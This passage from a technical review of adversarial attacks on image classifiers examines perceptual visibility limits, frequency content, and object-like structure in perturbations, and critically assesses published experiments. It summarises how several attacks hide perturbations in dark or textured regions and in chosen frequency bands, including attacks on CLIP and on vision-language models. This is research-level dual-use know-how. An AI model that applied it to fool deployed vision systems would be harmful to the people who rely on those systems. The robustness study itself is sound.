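The screen and the room also add light of their own. *ColorVideoVDP* (2024), a program that predicts which image differences people will see, computes the total as

L = (L_peak − L_black) · E(V) + L_black + L_refl

L_refl = reflectivity × room light / π

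where E(V) is the screen curve, L_peak the screen's maximum light, L_black what it emits when showing black, and L_refl the room light that it reflects. Typical reflectivities are 0.005 to 0.015 for matt screens and 0.01 to 0.05 for glossy ones.

Take a screen with a maximum of 200 candelas per square metre and a black level of 0.2. A matt version with a reflectivity of 0.01, in a dim room at 10 lux, reflects only 0.03. A glossy version with a reflectivity of 0.05, in a bright office at 500 lux, reflects about 8, which is far more than the black level. These are the resulting increases in light:

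| Change in pixel value | Dim room, matt screen | Bright room, glossy screen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 209% | 6% |
| 127 to 135 | 14% | 12% |
| 40 to 72 | 195% | 70% |
| 180 to 212 | 44% | 41% |

In the dim room, the change of 8 levels produces a much larger ratio at black than at mid-grey. In the bright room, the ratio at black is only half the ratio at mid-grey. For the 2018 settings, the dark change still produces the larger ratio in the bright room, but by a much smaller margin than in the dim room.

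But reflected light does not fully explain the JND formula. In the bright room, the formula's limit of 20 levels at black is a 17% increase in light, compared with 4% for its limit at mid-grey.

Some of the remaining gap may come from the eye. *elaTCSF* (2025), a model of how well people see flicker, follows Weber's law in bright light. In dim light, contrast sensitivity instead rises with the square root of the light reaching the retina, so people would need twice the contrast with a quarter of the light.

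The size of the dark area matters too. Someone looking at a sunlit street sees little in a small, dark doorway, because the eye has adapted to the bright street and because light from the street scatters inside the eye. A large dark photograph in a dim room lets the eye adapt to the dark. The JND rule therefore seems to suit small shadows in bright pictures or rooms best, and Weber's law larger areas that are dark but not black.

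The 2018 experiment was closer to the second case, because the room was dimmed and no original pixel had a value below 40. But each image appeared for only about a fifteenth of a second, so viewers' eyes had almost no time to adapt. How well they could see changes in dark areas would therefore also have depended on how bright the screen was beforehand. The dark-region claim is still plausible for these viewers.

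### Texture hides changes as well

People also notice changes less in textured areas than in smooth ones, an effect known as texture masking. Liu and colleagues demonstrated it by altering a 3 × 3 pixel patch of a photograph by 100 levels. The change was easy to spot in a smooth area and hard to find in a textured one.

Fernandez models the effect with the Sobel edge strength G at each pixel:

M = 0.115 × 16 · G^2.4 / (G² + 26²)

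and combines it with the brightness limit T:

total limit = T + M − 0.3 · min(T, M)

The last term avoids counting the two effects in full where they overlap. For the edge between 100 and 140 in the earlier Sobel example, G is 160 and M is about 13.6. The average brightness around the pixel on the dark side is 113, so T is about 3.9 and the total limit is about 16.4. In a flat area of the same brightness, the total limit would be only about 3.9.

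Wang and colleagues measure texture differently. They multiply the strongest response of four directional filters by a blurred Canny edge map, so fine texture gets no extra allowance unless the Canny detector finds edges nearby.

Texture makes it hard to judge informally how darkness affects the visibility of a perturbation. A perturbation may stand out in a shadow because the shadow is dark, or because the shadow has less texture than the rest of the picture.

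### Attacks that use these limits

Several attacks use visibility models to decide where to put their changes. Wang and colleagues multiply each step of a gradient-sign attack by the JND limit at that pixel:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + α · JND · sign(gradient)

They computed perturbations for 1,000 ImageNet photographs on an Inception-v3 network and tested the transfer to six other networks. Three ordinary attacks with ε = 14 served as the comparison. The team set the strength of the JND versions so that they would fool the networks about equally often, then asked ten volunteers to compare 50 images from each attack with the originals and rate them from 1 (very disturbing) to 5 (almost no visible distortion):

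| Attack | Success, ordinary | Success, with JND | Rating, ordinary | Rating, with JND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 27.8% | 27.8% | 1.79 | 2.88 |
| Many steps with momentum | 38.6% | 38.8% | 2.12 | 3.17 |
| The same, with randomly transformed inputs | 49.5% | 50.3% | 2.15 | 3.15 |

The ratings improved substantially, though a score of about 3 still means fair quality with acceptable distortion. To match the ordinary attacks, the JND versions had to exceed the JND model's limits by a factor of 2.2 to 2.35. By the printed formula, the one-step version could change a flat black area by 37 levels, compared with 14 for the ordinary attack.

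So an attacker can move much of a perturbation into dark and textured areas without lowering the attack's success rate, if they strengthen it enough there. This doesn't show that networks are especially sensitive in those areas, because the experiment varied the perturbation's strength along with its location and did not separate brightness from texture.

Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2020), in *AdvJND*, instead kept the maximum change the same, at ε = 51. They squared the JND limits, which exaggerates the differences between them. A limit of 20 then allows 44 times as much change as a limit of 3, and a further rule reduces small changes to a quarter of their size. The JND version of the one-step attack was less successful than the ordinary version. An Inception-v3 network classified 58% of ImageNet photographs correctly after the JND version and 44% after the ordinary one. With repeated steps,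 accuracy was 2.4% after the JND version and 1.3% after the ordinary one. On small pictures of clothing, which have plain backgrounds and little texture, using the JND weakened the repeated attack more, raising accuracy from 6% to 17%. Some loss of success is expected, because weighting by the JND makes the perturbation smaller at most pixels.

*GreedyFool* ranks each possible pixel change by how much it lowers the network's confidence, divided by an estimate of how visible it is. Under its formula, raising a pixel from 0 to 32 counts as about a quarter as visible as raising one from 127 to 159 in equally textured surroundings. Visibility estimates are lower in dark and textured places, so the perturbations will tend to collect there even if the network is equally sensitive everywhere. The attack succeeded on every image, but it had no limit on total visibility and could keep changing pixels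 until the network misclassified the image.

Other designs rely mainly on texture or on local sensitivity. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) keeps the perturbation smooth in flat areas but lets it be noisy in textured ones, and reports the same probability of success with less distortion. *IAP* (2025) applies a similar idea to patch attacks, which are confined to one part of the image. It starts from the original pixels and penalises each change according to how sensitive people are likely to be to changes there.

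### Are networks easier to fool in the dark?

The limits of human vision are a poor guide to how much distortion a network tolerates. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Deep Machine Vision*, trained a program to add as much distortion as possible without changing the answers of four classifiers. The classifiers tolerated an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 9.56 decibels, a typical change of about 85 levels. Existing models of human vision put the limit for people at 25 to 35 decibels, or about 5 to 14 levels. When Jin and colleagues instead added the same amount of random noise to CIFAR-10 images, the classifiers kept their original answer only 16% of the time. A network's tolerance depends so much on the pattern of the change that a single limit per pixel can't describe it.

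The closest test of contrast is Pan and Zufelt's *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). They halved or doubled the contrast of whole image collections, trained a new network on each version and attacked it. On handwritten digits, the network trained at half contrast was about 7 to 8 percentage points less accurate than the others under attack at ε = 2. Under a one-step attack at ε = 16, the gap grew to 33 points. The trend was mostly the same on small photographs. On ImageNet, every undefended network fell below 5% accuracy, so Pan and Zufelt drew no conclusion.

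The larger relative size of the perturbation may explain most of this result. A perturbation of 16 levels is 8% of a 200-level step, but 16% of the 100-level step that remains after the contrast is halved. If the new network doubled its first-layer weights to compensate, attacking it at ε = 16 would be like attacking the original at ε = 32. The experiment also changed whole images, so it can't show whether a dark part of a photograph is more vulnerable than a bright part.

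Low local contrast might affect a network more than darkness does. Neighbouring pixels often differ only slightly in shadows, but the same is true of a clear sky. The contrast explanation would fit the earlier finding that an ordinary Swin Transformer had larger gradients in flat regions than on edges, though that measurement did not sort the regions by brightness.

Other research on brightness addresses different questions. *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) found that a 70 × 70 pixel patch worked about as well after losing up to 65% of its brightness range, but this concerns the brightness of the patch, not of the area around it. *Non-Uniform Illumination Attack for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) changes the lighting of the image itself. *Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) tests networks on ImageNet pictures with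 altered brightness and remarks that very few studies have examined brightness.

No published experiment appears to compare how well the same attack works in dark and bright regions, so the dark-region claim is untested for networks. Attacks could even work less well in very dark regions, because pixels near black can't get much darker.

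## The spatial frequency of perturbations

The spatial frequencies in a perturbation depend on the network, its training images and the limits on the attack. Magnified perturbations often look like fine speckle, and several early defences tried to remove them by blurring or compressing the image. This approach relies on the assumption that perturbations consist of high frequencies, which is only partly true. Networks respond to a much wider range of frequencies than people seem to use when they recognise objects.

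### Splitting an image into waves

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, which are smooth light and dark stripes of different widths and directions. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, give the formula for an image of M × N pixels:

F(u, v) = Σₘ Σₙ x(m, n) · e^(−2πi(um/M + vn/N))

Here x(m, n) is a pixel value, and u and v are the numbers of cycles the wave completes down and across the image. F(u, v) is a complex number whose size gives the strength of the wave and whose angle, called the phase, gives the position of the stripes. Adding all the waves together recovers the image exactly.

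The pixel row 90 90 90 90 110 110 110 110 contains an edge. Leaving aside the row's average brightness, 85% of its energy (the sum of its waves' squared strengths) is in a wave that completes one cycle over the eight pixels. The other 15% is in a wave of three cycles, which sharpens the jump in the middle. An edge is therefore a mixture of low and high spatial frequencies.

A low-pass filter removes every wave above a chosen frequency and turns the rest back into an image, which looks blurred. A high-pass filter removes the coarse waves instead.

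Suppose a perturbation of a 224 × 224 image has equal energy at every frequency, as random noise does on average. A low-pass filter that halves the band in each direction keeps 112 × 112 of the 224 × 224 frequencies:

energy kept = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

L2 length kept = √(1/4) = 1/2

A perturbation that changes every pixel value by two levels has an L2 length of 3.04. The filter reduces this length to 1.52, which corresponds to a typical change of one level per value. A photograph loses a much smaller share of its energy because most of that energy is in the low frequencies.

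In the linear cat-and-dog example from the start of the report, the perturbation lowered the score by 1.18, from 1 to −0.18. If the weights are also spread evenly over the frequencies, such a filter cuts this drop to a quarter, about 0.3, and the answer stays "cat". An attacker who knows about the filter can put the perturbation's whole length of 3.04 into the frequencies it lets through, which makes the drop about 0.6. The attack still works if the attacker also doubles the typical change from two levels to four, which restores the full drop of 1.18.

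### The first careful test

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet photographs. A network given only the finest detail reached more than 50% accuracy, although people could see almost nothing in the images until the team rescaled their contrast. A network given only the coarsest patterns, which looked like blobs of colour, reached more than 30%. Because these networks were trained on filtered images, the result shows that fine detail contains useful information, but not how much a network trained on unfiltered images relies on it.

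To measure the sensitivity of ordinary networks, the team made Fourier heat maps. They added one wave at a time to the test images:

x′ = x + r · v · U(i, j)

U(i, j) is a wave with an L2 norm of 1, v sets its size, and r is randomly +1 or −1. The colour of each point on the map shows the network's error rate when one such wave is added to the images. The lowest frequencies are in the centre and the highest are at the borders.

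Ordinary networks were highly sensitive to waves of all but the lowest frequencies, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But the waves were large. On ImageNet they had a length of 15.7, which is a typical change of about 18 levels if that length applies to each colour channel. They also weren't fitted to the photograph or the network. A heat map therefore shows how much an arbitrary wave disturbs a network, and an attack at the same frequency could disturb it far more.

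The team then computed PGD perturbations, apparently on CIFAR-10, and averaged the frequency content of the successful ones. For the ordinary network, the energy was spread about evenly over all frequencies, so these perturbations are high-frequency only in comparison with photographs. For the adversarially trained network, the energy was concentrated more at lower frequencies, in a mix resembling that of photographs.

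Yin and colleagues concluded that removing fine detail should not be expected to make a network robust, because an attacker could easily find errors at lower frequencies. They thought this explained why JPEG compression had failed as a defence. They drew their conclusion from the heat map and did not test it by attacking a filtered network, but the linear example also supports it.

Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on images altered at low frequencies. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy from 90% to 73% on foggy images, where the change is mostly low-frequency, but raised accuracy from 70% to 82% on images with speckle noise.

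Another of their experiments shows that two patterns with the same mix of frequencies can affect a network quite differently. The team trained a network on images with random noise that had the same average strength at each frequency as fog. This made the network worse at recognising objects in fog, and in the heaviest fog its accuracy was 46%, compared with 74% for the ordinary network.

### Other photographs, other frequencies

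Many of the early measurements used CIFAR-10. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) compared it with ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet and found that CIFAR-10 was the exception. During attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the gradient was strongest at high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted it to lower ones. On the other two datasets, it was strongest at low to middle frequencies even without adversarial training. Shrinking the larger photographs didn't remove the difference, so image size alone doesn't explain it.

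They also confined attacks to chosen frequencies. At each step, the program transforms the gradient g, deletes the frequencies that are not allowed, transforms the result back and takes the sign:

δ = α · sign(D⁻¹(M · D(g)))

D is the transform, M is 1 for allowed frequencies and 0 for the others, and α is the step size. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency perturbations worked best against ordinary networks, and low-frequency perturbations worked best against adversarially trained ones. On ImageNet, adversarial training improved robustness at every frequency but did not reverse the pattern.

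Perturbations described as "low-frequency" can still contain high frequencies, for two reasons. First, the sign function adds finer waves. It turns the smooth wave 0.4 0.9 0.9 0.4 −0.4 −0.9 −0.9 −0.4 into four +1s and four −1s, which moves 15% of the energy to three cycles, as in the row of 90s and 110s. The team acknowledged this effect, which their L2 attacks avoid. Second, they used a cosine transform on blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and counted the first 33 of its 64 frequencies as low. In the usual ordering, these include stripes of 3.5 cycles in eight pixels, or 98 cycles across a 224-pixel photograph, where the maximum is 112.

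The definition may explain an apparent conflict with an earlier study by Sharma and colleagues. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) reports that, in that study, low-frequency attacks could fool adversarially trained ImageNet networks in some settings but did not easily fool ordinary ones.

Krishnamachari and colleagues measured the share of the gradient's energy at each frequency. Ordinary ImageNet networks were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle. CIFAR-10 networks were sensitive mainly to high frequencies, and networks trained on photographs of house numbers mainly to low ones. The perturbations had similar frequencies to the gradients, as expected from an attack that follows the gradient.

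They then changed which frequencies a network was sensitive to, by penalizing sensitivity outside a chosen band during training. When they attacked a network trained to be sensitive to middle frequencies, the perturbations also had mostly middle frequencies. This is better evidence than a comparison of existing networks, because they controlled the sensitivity directly. How fine a perturbation looks seems to depend largely on the network under attack, so perturbations have no typical frequency.

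### Transformers and image-language models

Chen and colleagues recently concluded that perturbations work through middle and high frequencies in convolutional networks, but through low and middle frequencies in transformers. They attacked both kinds of network with ε = 8, then passed the attacked images through low-pass filters of increasing bandwidth. When only the lowest frequencies remained, convolutional networks were about equally accurate on clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images. As the filters let through higher frequencies, accuracy on the attacked images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. Vision transformers were already 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones at low frequencies.

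Blurring an attacked image also removes part of the photograph, which makes these curves hard to interpret. A second experiment avoided this problem by combining the low frequencies of the attacked image with the high frequencies of the clean one, which adds only the coarse part of the perturbation to an intact photograph. On an ordinary ResNet-18, accuracy fell gradually as the team included more of the perturbation's frequencies, so no narrow band was responsible for the error. The team did not report this test for transformers.

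*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about CLIP's vision transformers. In all four versions it measured, about 90% or more of the gradient's energy on ImageNet was at middle and high frequencies. But most frequencies are middle or high. The paper gives no cutoff for "low" here, but if it was 40 cycles, the usual radius of the paper's filter, the energy was spread almost evenly across frequencies. A circle of that radius contains 10% of the frequencies in a 224-pixel image, and the low frequencies had 10% to 11% of the energy for the three versions that take such images. For the fourth, which takes 336-pixel images, the circle contains 4.5% of the frequencies, and the low frequencies had 5.2% of the energy.

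Their attacks give better evidence that CLIP is more sensitive to finer patterns. An attack confined to low frequencies needed ε = 16, eight times as much as a high-frequency attack, to do the same damage, and it left visible wavy marks. If CLIP were equally sensitive to all frequencies, an attacker confined to a tenth of them would need a perturbation only about √10, or 3.2, times as large.

The conflict with Chen and colleagues may come from image size. Their largest photographs were 64 pixels wide, and the finest wave in a CIFAR-10 photograph has 16 cycles per image, which would count as coarse in a 224-pixel photograph. On full-size ImageNet photographs, Krishnamachari and colleagues also found that a vision transformer was sensitive to middle and high frequencies.

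Low-pass filtering only partly protects CLIP. In tests on 16 datasets with ε = 1, it raised average accuracy under attack from 1% to 35%, but lowered accuracy on clean images by about 7 points. Against a stronger attack with ε = 4, accuracy with the filter was between 7% and 31%, depending on the type of dataset. Nie and colleagues appear to have computed these perturbations without accounting for the filter, so an attacker who knew about it should be able to lower accuracy further. They also tried an attack that only adjusts the colours of the whole image. It cut CLIP's accuracy from 64% to 2%, and their defence, which uses a low-pass filter as its guide, raised this only to 4%.

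Image-language models that write text can also be sensitive to particular frequency bands. In *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) altered images without access to the models' weights, by repeatedly trying several changes and keeping the most effective one. Changes to middle frequencies made captions from Qwen and BLIP models shorter and less informative. Changes to high frequencies altered the models' judgements of whether a picture was real or computer-generated. The most effective frequencies may therefore depend on the task, even for the same model.

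### The band people use

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured which frequencies people and networks need to recognise objects. In their study, 14 people and 76 networks sorted 1,100 ImageNet photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and clock. People had unlimited time. The photographs were grey, with a fifth of their original contrast. Most also had random noise confined to one of seven frequency bands, each an octave wide, so its highest frequency was double its lowest. The noise had a standard deviation of 5 to 41 levels.

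If noise in some band ruins recognition, the observer must have needed that band. For each band, the team found the noise strength that brought accuracy down to 50%. They fitted a bell curve to the results and took its width at half its height:

bandwidth in octaves = 2σ · √(ln 4)

where σ is the curve's standard deviation. For people, σ was 0.42, so the band was 1.0 octave wide. Its centre was at about 40 cycles per image. It therefore runs from roughly 28 to 56 cycles, or waves four to eight pixels long in a 224-pixel photograph. Earlier experiments had found a similarly narrow band for letters.

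The width is a rough estimate. The fitted curve implies that noise lowered people's average accuracy to 50% in only two of the seven bands, those centred at 28 and 56 cycles. When the team fitted a curve to each person separately, the average width was 1.4 octaves.

The networks' bands were much wider, from 2.3 octaves for a vision transformer to 6.0 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The supplement doesn't quite match this range. Its fitted values make a different network the narrowest and imply a width of nearly 9 octaves for another, and it lists the adversarially trained ResNet-50 among the networks too inaccurate to test. The main finding, that the networks' bands are at least twice as wide as the human one, doesn't depend on these details. Noise that is too fine or too coarse to interfere with human recognition can therefore still cause a network to make errors.

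Networks with more adversarial training had wider bands, even though they were harder to attack. This looks inconsistent with Yin and colleagues' finding that adversarial training protects against fine noise. The low contrast may partly explain this, because Yin and colleagues also found that adversarially trained networks are less accurate on images with reduced contrast. If a network is already less accurate on pale grey photographs, less noise of any kind is needed to bring its accuracy below 50%. The result also weakens Subramanian and colleagues' suggestion that narrowing a network's band might make it more robust.

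### Were the 2018 modulations in the right band?

Elsayed and colleagues described "mid-frequency" modulations that crossed the edges of objects, but did not say which frequencies they meant. Their images were 15.24 cm wide on the screen, so the human band, if it applies to them, corresponds to light and dark bars about 1.4 to 2.7 mm wide. Bars of that width could visibly break up an animal's outline, so their description is plausible. The networks' wider bands generally also include these frequencies, which might help a perturbation transfer to people.

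But the masking experiment used random noise rather than bars aligned with an outline, and the noise had to be strong to disrupt recognition. The fitted curve puts the human threshold at a standard deviation of about 20 levels in the most sensitive bands. The photographs had a fifth of the normal contrast, so this is comparable to about 100 levels on ordinary photographs. The 2018 perturbations changed no pixel by more than 32 levels when the correct answer was available. The brief viewing in the 2018 experiment probably made people easier to disturb, but nobody has measured the human band under those conditions with the same images.

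The perturbations in the flipped control (*flip*) were as strong at middle frequencies as those in *adv*, so frequency alone can't explain why people made more mistakes on *adv*. If the modulations contributed to the difference, the relevant detail in the 2018 description is that they crossed the object's edges.

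## Object outlines and parts inside perturbations

A perturbation computed on one ordinary network usually looks like speckle. But averaging the perturbations from hundreds of networks for the same photograph reveals the photographed object, usually clearly enough for people to name it. The averaged pattern also fools networks that weren't used to make it. However, it differs from the perturbation computed on any single network, which limits what it can explain.

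### Averaging 2,700 perturbations

In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues reasoned that a network trained on human labels must rely partly on features that people recognise, so an attack should change some of them. They suggested that these features are hard to see in a perturbation because the network's gradient is noisy and because each network has learned only some of the useful features. Averaging perturbations from different networks should help with both problems, because the noise partly cancels and the networks contribute different features.

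The team used 200 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of 20 classes such as tree frog, ambulance and teapot, and attacked 270 networks. For each network they made ten copies of the photograph, added different random noise to each copy and computed a perturbation. The average is

V(x) = (1 / mn) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢ(x + Nᵢⱼ)

where m is the number of networks (270), n the number of copies (10), Nᵢⱼ the added noise and Vᵢ the perturbation from network i. The main attack was the repeated gradient-sign attack, with ε at about 5 and 50 steps.

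If k perturbations contain independent noise with a standard deviation of s, the noise in their sum has a variance of k · s², so the noise in their average has a standard deviation of s/√k. For 2,700 perturbations, √k is about 52. Suppose all the networks share a change of 0.2 levels at some pixel, and the noise there has a standard deviation of 2 levels. In a single perturbation, the noise is ten times as large as the shared change. Averaging reduces the noise to about 0.04 levels, which makes the shared change about five times as large as the noise.

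The 2,700 perturbations are not fully independent, however. Ten copies from one network share that network's peculiarities, which only the averaging over 270 networks can reduce, by a factor of about 16. Different networks can resemble each other too. If the noise in any two perturbations has a correlation of r, the standard deviation of the average is

s · √[(1 + (k − 1) · r) / k]

With r = 0.01, the noise falls about tenfold instead of 52-fold, and adding more copies barely reduces it further. Averaging therefore keeps whatever the networks have in common, including any non-robust features they all learned from similar data.

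When Menn and colleagues left out the added noise and averaged one perturbation per network, the objects were fainter but still visible, so the noise does not create the shapes.

### Negatives of the object and features of another class

In an untargeted attack, the averaged perturbation looks like a negative of the object. The team calls this the masking effect, which is unrelated to the masks that followed the images in the 2018 experiment. To see why an attack might produce a negative, suppose a network detects stripes by giving four neighbouring pixels the weights −1, 1, −1 and 1. The pixel values 100 140 100 140 then add 80 to the score. An attacker with ε = 5 changes them to 105 135 105 135, which lowers the contribution to 60. The perturbation is 5 −5 5 −5, a faint negative of the stripes.

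This "masking" lowers the object's contrast only slightly, so people can still see the object. In one example, the DenseNet-121 network classified a clean photograph as a tree frog with 87.5% probability. With the averaged perturbation added, it classified the photograph as an African chameleon with 81% probability.

To display the patterns, the team reversed their sign and stretched their contrast. They also left out the usual clipping to the allowed pixel range, because clipping alone would make a perturbation look somewhat like a negative of the photograph. It stops white pixels from getting brighter and black ones from getting darker. The team showed with a picture of a lemon that clipping made the pattern look more like the original.

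Targeted attacks can make features of the target class appear, which the team calls the generation effect. When they attacked an image of a Siamese cat with "tiger" as the target, the cat's fur became more orange, its stripes became stronger and its blue eyes turned orange. When the target for an image of a hen was "cock", the hen's crest became larger and redder and its feathers became brighter.

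The evidence for generation is weaker than for masking because it consists of examples. The team chose pairs of similar classes because there are many ways to make a car more like a snake, and the changes from different networks tend to cancel. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) offers some further support, reporting that perturbations look more meaningful as an attack combines more networks. Similarly, the dog in the 2018 cat picture faded when Elsayed and colleagues used fewer networks. In both cases, the researchers were judging their own images by eye.

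### What people and test networks recognised

For masking, Menn and colleagues tested whether people could name the object from the perturbation alone. They divided the 200 averaged perturbations into four sets and showed each set to twelve people, who chose among the 20 classes. After dropping the highest and lowest scores in each set, the team found an average accuracy of 80.7%, compared with 5% expected from guessing.

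This is a high score for patterns that came from attacks, but the classes were quite distinct, and a rough shape may be enough to tell a broom from a pizza. The correct answer was also the class of the original photograph, so the result shows that people could recognise the object under attack, but not that they could see why a network would misclassify it.

The team didn't have the resources to show people the single-network perturbations. Instead, they tested these and the averaged perturbations on VGG-16, a network they had not attacked. VGG-16 classified 56.0% of the averaged perturbations as the original class, compared with 5.5% of those computed on ResNet-50 alone. With two other attacks, its accuracy was 38% on the averaged perturbations and about 5% on the single-network ones.

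Handwritten digits are an exception. A test network recognised 46% of the digit perturbations that Carlini and Wagner's attack produced on a single network, and 44% of the averaged ones. The team noted that the single-network perturbations already had clear shapes and little noise. Perturbations of plain images may therefore be readable without averaging.

To measure how well the ImageNet perturbations worked as attacks, the team changed every pixel value by 5 levels up or down, according to the sign of the perturbation. This made all the perturbations equally large. The test networks' accuracy was as follows:

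| Test network | Clean images | Random noise | Perturbation from ResNet-50 | Averaged perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BN-Inception | 81.5% | 83.0% | 64.0% | 16.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 83.5% | 83.5% | 58.5% | 10.5% |
| VGG-16 | 79.0% | 79.5% | 67.5% | 12.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 83.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% | 13.0% |

The averaged perturbation transfers far better than the one from ResNet-50. This fits the team's explanation that a perturbation fools other networks to the extent that it changes features they share.

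The last row gives less support to the idea that visible features explain how an attack fools its own target. ResNet-50 misclassified every image with its own perturbations, in which VGG-16 detected no trace of the object. With the averaged perturbations, whose content people could recognise, ResNet-50 had 13% accuracy. The paper's overall averages, 63.3% for the single-network perturbations and 13.2% for the averaged ones, appear to exclude this row.

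### Is the shape in each perturbation?

Averaging many perturbations can reveal an object even if no single perturbation looks like it. An experiment by Menn and colleagues shows this with the one-pixel attack, a search method that, in their version, changed three pixels at a time. Three pixels can't outline an object such as a teapot, yet the object appeared when the team averaged thousands of these perturbations for an image. The average shows which pixels the attacks tend to change. An object's appearance in the average therefore doesn't establish the team's conclusion that features people can identify are present in the individual perturbations and that averaging merely uncovers them.

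Gradient attacks change nearly every pixel, so each of their perturbations could contain a version of the whole shape, though possibly a very faint one. In the earlier example, with a shared change of 0.2 levels in noise of 2 levels, the shared part has only 1% of the energy of a single perturbation. To find out whether that 1% or the other 99% fools the network, one could subtract the averaged pattern from a single-network perturbation and test what is left, but the team reports no such test.

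They do have evidence that the shared part depends little on the type of attack. They compared perturbations from three gradient attacks using cosine similarity, which is 1 for patterns that differ only in scale and 0 for unrelated ones. Inside the object's outline, the similarity was 0.13 to 0.31 for perturbations from a single network and 0.43 to 0.64 for perturbations averaged over many networks. Different attacks on many networks therefore produce similar patterns, as one would expect if the patterns reflect the photograph and what the networks have learned from similar photographs.

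### Inside and outside the outline

The most direct test of object features used hand-drawn masks marking which pixels belong to the object. The team split each averaged perturbation into the part inside the object's outline, which they call the "contour", and the part outside it, and again set every change to 5 levels. The inside part lowered average accuracy on the four test networks from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack, while the outside part lowered it to between 60.6% and 69.0%.

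The part of the perturbation inside the outline lowered accuracy much more than the part outside, although it covered less of the image (about 45%). Stronger perturbations widened the gap. In a version without added noise, changes of about 25 levels inside the outline cut accuracy to 11.3%, while the outside part never brought it below 61.4%.

These results show that the location of a perturbation matters. They are weaker evidence that recognisable features matter, because the "contour" is the object's whole area, not just its outline. It includes fur texture, shading and fine speckle as well as ears and eyes. A network that identified frogs from a skin pattern invisible to people would therefore also be easiest to attack on the frog. The team chose this broad definition because it is hard to say exactly which pixels make up a recognisable feature.

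The processing may have put the outside part at a disadvantage too. Where the networks' perturbations have little in common, their average is close to zero and its sign is mostly noise. Setting every change to 5 levels amplifies this noise to full strength, and random noise of that size did not lower accuracy. If the perturbations are less similar across networks in the background than on the object, the test partly measures that difference in similarity. An attack on one network might rely more on the background than these results suggest.

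A better control would keep the perturbation inside the outline but break its match with the object, for example by turning it upside down within the same area. If accuracy recovered, that would show that the arrangement of the changes matters as well as their location. The experimenter would still have to separate the parts people can name from the fine texture around them.

### Gradients that look like objects

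With robust networks, a single gradient can show the object without averaging. Tsipras and colleagues plotted how strongly each pixel affected the loss. For ordinary networks the plots looked like noise, but for adversarially trained ones they followed edges and other visible features of the object. The only processing was rescaling the values and clipping extreme ones.

The team then attacked both kinds of network with perturbations much larger than those used in training. The perturbed images for ordinary networks looked like noisy versions of the originals, while those for robust networks often looked like examples of another class. Blending the robust networks' images with the originals gave a fairly smooth and plausible transition between the classes.

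Tsipras and colleagues proposed that adversarial training brings a network closer to human vision because it forces the network to ignore small pixel changes, as people do. This explanation is incomplete, because a network could ignore those changes and still rely on different features from the ones people use. The team called their experiments "only exploratory".

The effect doesn't require adversarial training. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised large gradients during training. They judged the resulting gradients easier to interpret than those of ordinary or adversarially trained networks. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) combines several resolutions of an image in one classifier. Attacks on this classifier also changed images in ways that people could interpret. One turned parts of a bicycle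 frame into the body of a snake, though it used ε = 64.

The robustness of this last classifier is disputed. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) argues that some apparently successful attacks on it exceeded the size limit. It also describes attacks within the usual limit of ε = 8 that changed a house into a road for both people and the classifier. It makes little sense to count such an image as a failure of the classifier if the picture now shows a road.

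### Why robust gradients follow the object

Menn and colleagues suggest that robust training does something similar to their averaging. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value in ordinary photographs. A linear classifier with weights of 10 and −8 then gives the same scores as one with weights of 1 and 1, because both pairs add up to 2. But an attacker who can change each pixel by one level can change the first classifier's score by 18 and the second's by only 2. Training against attacks therefore favours the second pair, and removes the large opposite weights, which would look like speckle in a plot of the gradient, without reducing accuracy.

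*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) develops a more general version of this idea. Natural photographs make up a tiny fraction of all possible pixel grids, and we can picture them as a thin, curved sheet, or manifold, in a space with one dimension per pixel value. A small step along the sheet gives another plausible photograph, perhaps with a slightly longer muzzle, while a step off it adds something photographs don't contain, such as random speckle.

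Let g be the gradient of a network's output, g_on the part of it along the sheet and g_off the part at right angles to the sheet. Random noise with a small standard deviation σ changes the output by about g · noise, so the average squared change is σ²‖g‖². Noise confined to directions off the sheet gives σ²‖g_off‖². The share of a network's sensitivity that lies off the sheet is therefore

‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

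which also measures how far the gradient points away from plausible photographs. If the part along the sheet has length 3 and the part off it has length 4, the share is 16/25, or 64%. If training cuts the second part to 1, the share falls to 1/10. The gradient now consists mostly of changes that could occur in a photograph, so it should look less like noise.

Robust training does not distinguish between directions along the sheet and directions off it. However, a classifier has to respond to some changes along the sheet to tell cats from dogs. It can ignore changes off the sheet with little loss, so its responses to those are the easiest to suppress.

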